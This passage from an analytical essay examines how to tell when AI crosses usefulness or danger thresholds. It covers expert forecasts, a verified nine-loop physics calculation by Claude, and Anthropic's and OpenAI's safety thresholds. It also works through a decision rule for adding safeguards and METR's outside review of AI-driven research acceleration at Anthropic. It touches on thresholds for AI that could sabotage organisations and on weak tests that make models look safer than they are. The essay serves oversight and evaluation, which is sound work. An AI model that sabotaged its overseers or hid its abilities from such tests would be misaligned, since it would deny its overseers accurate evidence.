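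The January forecast was too low, but the March guess may prove too high. By November, the leading horizon was reportedly about 40 hours. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be around 50 hours at the end of December, twice the January median and half the March guess. METR had also changed its tasks by November, so that figure isn't a clean test of either prediction.

When a horizon doubles this quickly, a twofold error in estimating it shifts the forecast date by less than four months. That is accurate enough for many decisions, as long as the forecaster is right about which horizon a user needs.

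Expert forecasts about virology were much further off. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when a model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting questions. The typical answer was 2030 or later, but the institute reported that OpenAI's o3 already appeared to have done so by April 2025, about five years sooner.

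Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, they expected about five times as many novices with AI models to complete Active Site's core tasks as actually did. Together, these results suggest that people underestimated how soon models would answer questions well and overestimated how much good answers would help in the laboratory. Forecasting when AI will become useful requires judging both.

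Two surveys are too few to show how experts usually err. It would help if forecasters gave ranges, as Cotra did, and made many predictions that others could score. If a forecaster's ranges are meant to contain the true value 60% of the time, one miss is unremarkable, but eight misses in ten would suggest that the ranges are too narrow. OpenAI's finding that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field is much harder to check. As EconoTimes explains, the scientists were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, and nobody can observe how long it would have taken without AI.

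### Problems set in advance

Specialists can also name an unsolved problem and say they will take AI seriously once AI solves it. Choosing the problem in advance prevents people from deciding afterwards that whatever AI managed to do was important. Because the problem is unsolved, a model can't have memorised the answer.

Von Hippel's challenge to AI companies was of this kind. In August 2026, von Hippel listed several unsolved problems in scattering amplitudes, a field von Hippel used to work in. Physicists use amplitudes to predict what happens when particles collide, and calculate them through a series of corrections called loops. Each extra loop requires far more work. One of the problems was to calculate the ninth loop for one standard case in a simplified theory, where Lance Dixon's group had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

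Anthropic told von Hippel at the end of the month that Claude had completed the nine-loop calculation. Two of the company's physicists had given the publicly available model Fable 5.1 a single prompt describing the problem, then asked only for progress reports every few hours. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026) reports that Claude did the calculation in two independent ways and that all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients agreed. Dixon then verified the result. Each calculation cost between $1,000 and $2,000.

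This is good evidence of a first success and, unlike the result alone, shows that the success was affordable. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), a post on the blog 4gravitons, von Hippel compares the cost with the $15 million spent on the Navier–Stokes problem. A result that costs millions shows what is possible, but an ordinary physicist could try for one that costs $1,000. Challenges should therefore set a spending limit, as von Hippel's did by limiting computing power to what a typical academic could afford.

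The result is much weaker evidence that Claude is dependable. One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as about 5%. Anthropic also chose which of von Hippel's problems to solve. If a company privately tried ten problems and had a 5% chance of solving each, it would have a 40% chance of solving at least one. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but a published success can't rule it out. Von Hippel, whom Anthropic paid to write about the result, hasn't seen the model's logs but found no reason to doubt the company's account. Because the model is public, other physicists can test it on similar problems.

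Specialists can also misjudge how hard a problem is. Von Hippel had expected the ninth loop to require a new technique, because the known method seemed to need too much computing power. But the known method was enough, and another group got most of the result at around the same time with much less help from AI. The calculation therefore shows that Claude can follow a long and difficult method with little supervision, but not that it can invent a new one.

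One verified result does not make other claims more credible. After the success, readers contacted von Hippel about more impressive breakthroughs they believed they had made with AI. Von Hippel replied in a post on 4gravitons, *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong* (2026). Anthropic's physicists had two matching calculations and an expert to verify them, but an amateur may have no way to tell a real discovery from a convincing mistake. Schwartz observes that even professional scientists often feel a disconnect between AI's famous results and their own attempts to use it.

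A larger set of problems would show more about dependability. Suppose several specialists chose 20 problems, fixed a budget for each and required developers to report every attempt. If a model solved five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such problems would be 9% to 49%. At $3,000 for a pair of calculations that check each other, a success rate of 25% would mean an average cost of $12,000 per correct result. A physicist could then determine whether AI has become useful by comparing that with the cost of doing the work by hand.

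### How early and how reliable?

Expert forecasts can give the earliest warning of a crossing, followed by challenge problems and then usage records. If researchers measure usage repeatedly and have a comparison group, usage records are the most reliable sign, followed by challenge problems and then expert forecasts.

| Evidence | When it is available | How reliably it signals a crossing |
|---|---|---|
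| Expert forecasts | Months or years before | Low, with errors from a few months to about five years |
| Challenge problems | At a first success, often before AI is worth paying for | Moderate if the cost is low and developers report failures, otherwise low |
| Usage records | Usually during or after the crossing | Fairly high with repeated measurements and random access, low from one snapshot |

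Usage evidence can come late and still arrive before formal studies. In software, a quarterly survey of the same programmers might have shown by early 2026 that many had come to rely on agents, months before the large studies of output came out. Measuring how much they gained would have required a trial.

How much warning a challenge problem gives depends on how long it takes to get from a first success to regular use at a reasonable cost, and nobody knows how long that is. Physicists could find out for scattering amplitudes by recording each later attempt at a comparable calculation, including the failures, the cost and the time spent checking, and seeing when using Claude becomes cheaper than doing without it.

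## How do developers decide that a threshold has been crossed?

Usage records come too late for some decisions. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer needs to know before people start using it that way. Leading developers have therefore written safety policies that describe dangerous abilities in advance. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which such a policy calls for stronger safeguards. Developers have acted several times without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. A short calculation shows why this can be sensible.

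### Thresholds, tests and buffers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The other two thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage organisations that rely on them, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December.

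OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classes abilities as "High" if they could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if they could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI doesn't release a model with High abilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical abilities needs safeguards even during development.

Because safeguards take time to build, a company needs a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose it tests every three months, takes a month to analyse the results and needs four months to prepare. A model could pass the warning level just after a test, so that level has to be about eight months of progress below the threshold. Time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, which means they grow 4.7-fold in eight months, so the warning level should be about a fifth of the dangerous horizon. If progress became twice as fast,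 horizons would grow 22-fold in eight months, and the warning level would have to be less than a twentieth of the dangerous horizon.

Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. In an example in the current policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If ninefold growth took only six months, the buffer would last about five.

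Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large it should be. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research.

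### The decision rule

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that a model has crossed a threshold. Adding safeguards to a model that hasn't crossed is a false alarm, with a cost F that includes engineers' time and blocked requests from honest researchers. Leaving them off a model that has crossed is a miss, with a cost M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of waiting is pM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

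p > F / (F + M)

If missing a crossed threshold is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of a crossing reaches 10%, or 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. Waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to believe when the threshold concerns biological weapons.

M should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent half of the total harm, a ratio of 9 becomes 4.5, and the developer should act at a probability of 18%.

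Tests rarely come close to proving that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% probability that it has, and runs a test that flags 80% of models that have crossed and 20% of those that haven't. A flagged model then has about a 17% chance of having crossed. It probably hasn't, but a developer who acts at a 10% probability should still add the safeguards.

### Acting without proof in biology and cybersecurity

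In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. The company had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but said it could no longer do so. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed weaker safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A developer under that rule has to act when it is unsure, much as the calculation recommends when misses would do serious harm.

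OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI called the decision precautionary, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

It is still unclear whether these were false alarms. Active Site's trial of models from mid-2025 found no significant benefit on its core laboratory tasks, but it was too small to rule out a doubling. Its results came out about nine months after Anthropic's decision. A developer that waited for them would have gone without the safeguards meanwhile and still lacked an answer.

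A developer can also reduce the harm from false alarms. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, but the company exempts some trusted users from them. If legitimate researchers can keep working, F is smaller, and acting makes sense at a lower probability that the threshold has been crossed.

Both companies continued to act on uncertain evidence in 2026. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risks for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the reports no longer depended on that judgement.

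In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. If Astra has these abilities, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

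### A threshold for AI research

The threshold for AI research is harder to test because it concerns how fast a company is progressing, not just what one model can do. Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet it. The first is for models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for progress to accelerate dramatically. This requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI's overall abilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

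Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed has to produce two years' worth of progress, or an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

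Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the experiments behind better algorithms also need computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work nine times as fast to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Cotra estimates that they may now need to work about ten times as fast, because each further improvement is harder to find.

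*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right given how badly the developers in its first trial judged their own speed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, examine evidence that developers normally keep private. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

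METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but didn't ask to test those models itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that a single jump in ability could explain the public models if they were the only evidence. The scores for the unreleased models were important because they make a lasting change of pace more likely.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

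| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress sped up to 1.9 times the old rate, AI would have contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI alone would therefore not have doubled the pace, but the policy requires only that AI was plausibly a substantial cause. Lorica stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the finding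 may not extend to more complex work.

Readers can't check the central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster. He may be right, but the same argument would apply to almost any strong evidence that AI research is accelerating, so the public may never be able to check a finding like this one.

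METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

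METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR regards as an early warning.

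### Expected progress instead of observed progress

At the start of November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, it had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that this can be consistent with the amended filing, because the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

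The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for a decision about safeguards. Treating the interval from METR's main benchmark analysis as a range of likely values gives roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. At that probability, acting would be worthwhile unless a false alarm did more than two-thirds as much harm as a miss.

Developers also have a good reason to count expected progress. METR's benchmark analysis used about a year of scores from after the pace changed, and its interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic's models would have made two years of normal progress while the company collected that evidence. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, which gives the company more freedom over when to declare that it has met the threshold.

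Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argued before the announcement that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is plausible but not certain, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow. If the company's fastest earlier period was 20% faster than that baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 times would be about 1.6 times under the policy's test.

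Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop development. Anthropic promises to delay its work if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model this capable, unless it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Its policy also requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has not said that any particular model has crossed it, so it is unclear whether a determination about expected progress triggers the review.

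### Are the thresholds too vague?

Anthropic concedes in its policy's changelog that the threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has revised the wording twice since February. The February version could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. By the calculation above, researchers would have to work nine times as fast under the first reading and twice as fast under the second.

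A model reaches OpenAI's equivalent level, High, if its effect compared with 2024 is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It isn't obvious how to measure this. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also points out that the framework doesn't describe its capability tests in detail.

Anthropic replies that fixed tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too soon, so it relies on an overall argument about a model's abilities. These flaws are a good reason to update the tests but a weaker reason to change the threshold. A company that changes the threshold could reduce suspicion by publishing whether its earlier models would have crossed it under the new wording.

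### Can developers judge themselves?

Developers have an interest in finding that their models haven't crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report. In May 2025, eight days before it applied its stronger safeguards, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard those safeguards had to meet. The company explained that the risks in question didn't require this protection.

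METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found in May that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The staff survey in the report was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

Reviewers depend on the company for access, though, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in a smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers have less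 reason to trust a favourable review if the company could have blocked a critical one.

### Weak tests and frequent alarms

Weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low and said it was now tracking such gaps.

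More generally, the decision rule implies that a low score should reassure a developer less when the test is weak. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model has crossed the threshold, and that a good test would flag 80% of models that have crossed it and 20% of those that haven't. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance falls to 6%, and a developer who adds the safeguards at 10% can wait. If poor elicitation means the test flags only 40% of models that have crossed, the chance after the same result is 16%, and the developer should add the safeguards.

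A developer who acts at a 10% probability will raise many false alarms even when the rule is working as intended. If the probability is just above 10% each time, about nine alarms in ten will be false. When a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, those nine false alarms together do only as much harm as the one miss that the tenth alarm prevents.

False alarms become a problem if people stop responding to alarms. A developer can reduce this risk by matching the response to the probability that the threshold has been crossed. Rerunning a test unnecessarily might be a hundredth as bad as missing a crossed threshold, so a rerun is worthwhile at a probability of about 1%. Delaying a release unnecessarily might be a third as bad as a miss, so a delay is worthwhile only at 25% or more. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible,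 though it doesn't yet define them for AI research.

### Designing an alarm for a scientific field

The same rule works for deciding when to adopt AI. Suppose a biology institute wants to know when agents can choose experiments well enough to save its scientists time. Trying an agent that isn't ready wastes two weeks, while overlooking one that is ready wastes 18 weeks. The institute should start a trial once it thinks there is a 10% chance that agents have crossed the usefulness threshold.

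The institute should fix that threshold before testing any agent. To do this, it needs to time how long scientists take to choose an experiment and to check a suggestion, and estimate how often their own choices turn out badly. In the earlier example, that last figure lowered the required success rate from 98% to 53%. If the institute waits until it has seen the scores, enthusiasts and sceptics will each be tempted to pick a threshold that suits them.

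The tasks should come from the institute's unpublished records, including records of failed experiments, and should stay private so that developers can't train models on them. When the institute tests an agent through a company's servers, it needs the company to agree not to keep the tasks for training, and it needs to hold back some tasks in case that agreement fails.

Each task should have separate scores for intermediate steps, such as reading the data, noticing a faulty control, proposing useful experiments and ranking them. An agent that proposes the right experiment but ranks it second gets the final answer wrong, yet it may need only one improvement to be useful. The institute could test more often once an agent succeeds on all but one step, and run the trial only with agents that also improve on the remaining step.

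The institute should run every task at least twice to see whether an agent can repeat its successes, and spend the rest of its budget on more tasks. It should also give every agent the same tools, general advice and computing budget, so that scores from different models are comparable.

The institute should retest after each major model release and at least once a quarter, or sooner if a log-odds forecast suggests that a crossing is near. However, frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a crossing, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of doing so at least once. Confirming each positive result immediately with a second test on unused tasks cuts this to about 2%. But if each test detects a real crossing 80% of the time, an agent that has crossed the threshold will pass both tests only 64% of the time. An institute that loses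 much more from a miss than from a false alarm may prefer to start the trial after one positive result.

Finally, someone with no financial interest in the agents or in the institute's decision should review the results. The reviewer needs to see every run, including the failures, and to be free to publish disagreements and say whether anything withheld affected the conclusion. The institute should agree to these terms before testing begins, when neither side knows whether the results will embarrass it. It should also publish the tests that raised no alarm, because other laboratories need them to estimate how often the alarm misses a crossed threshold.
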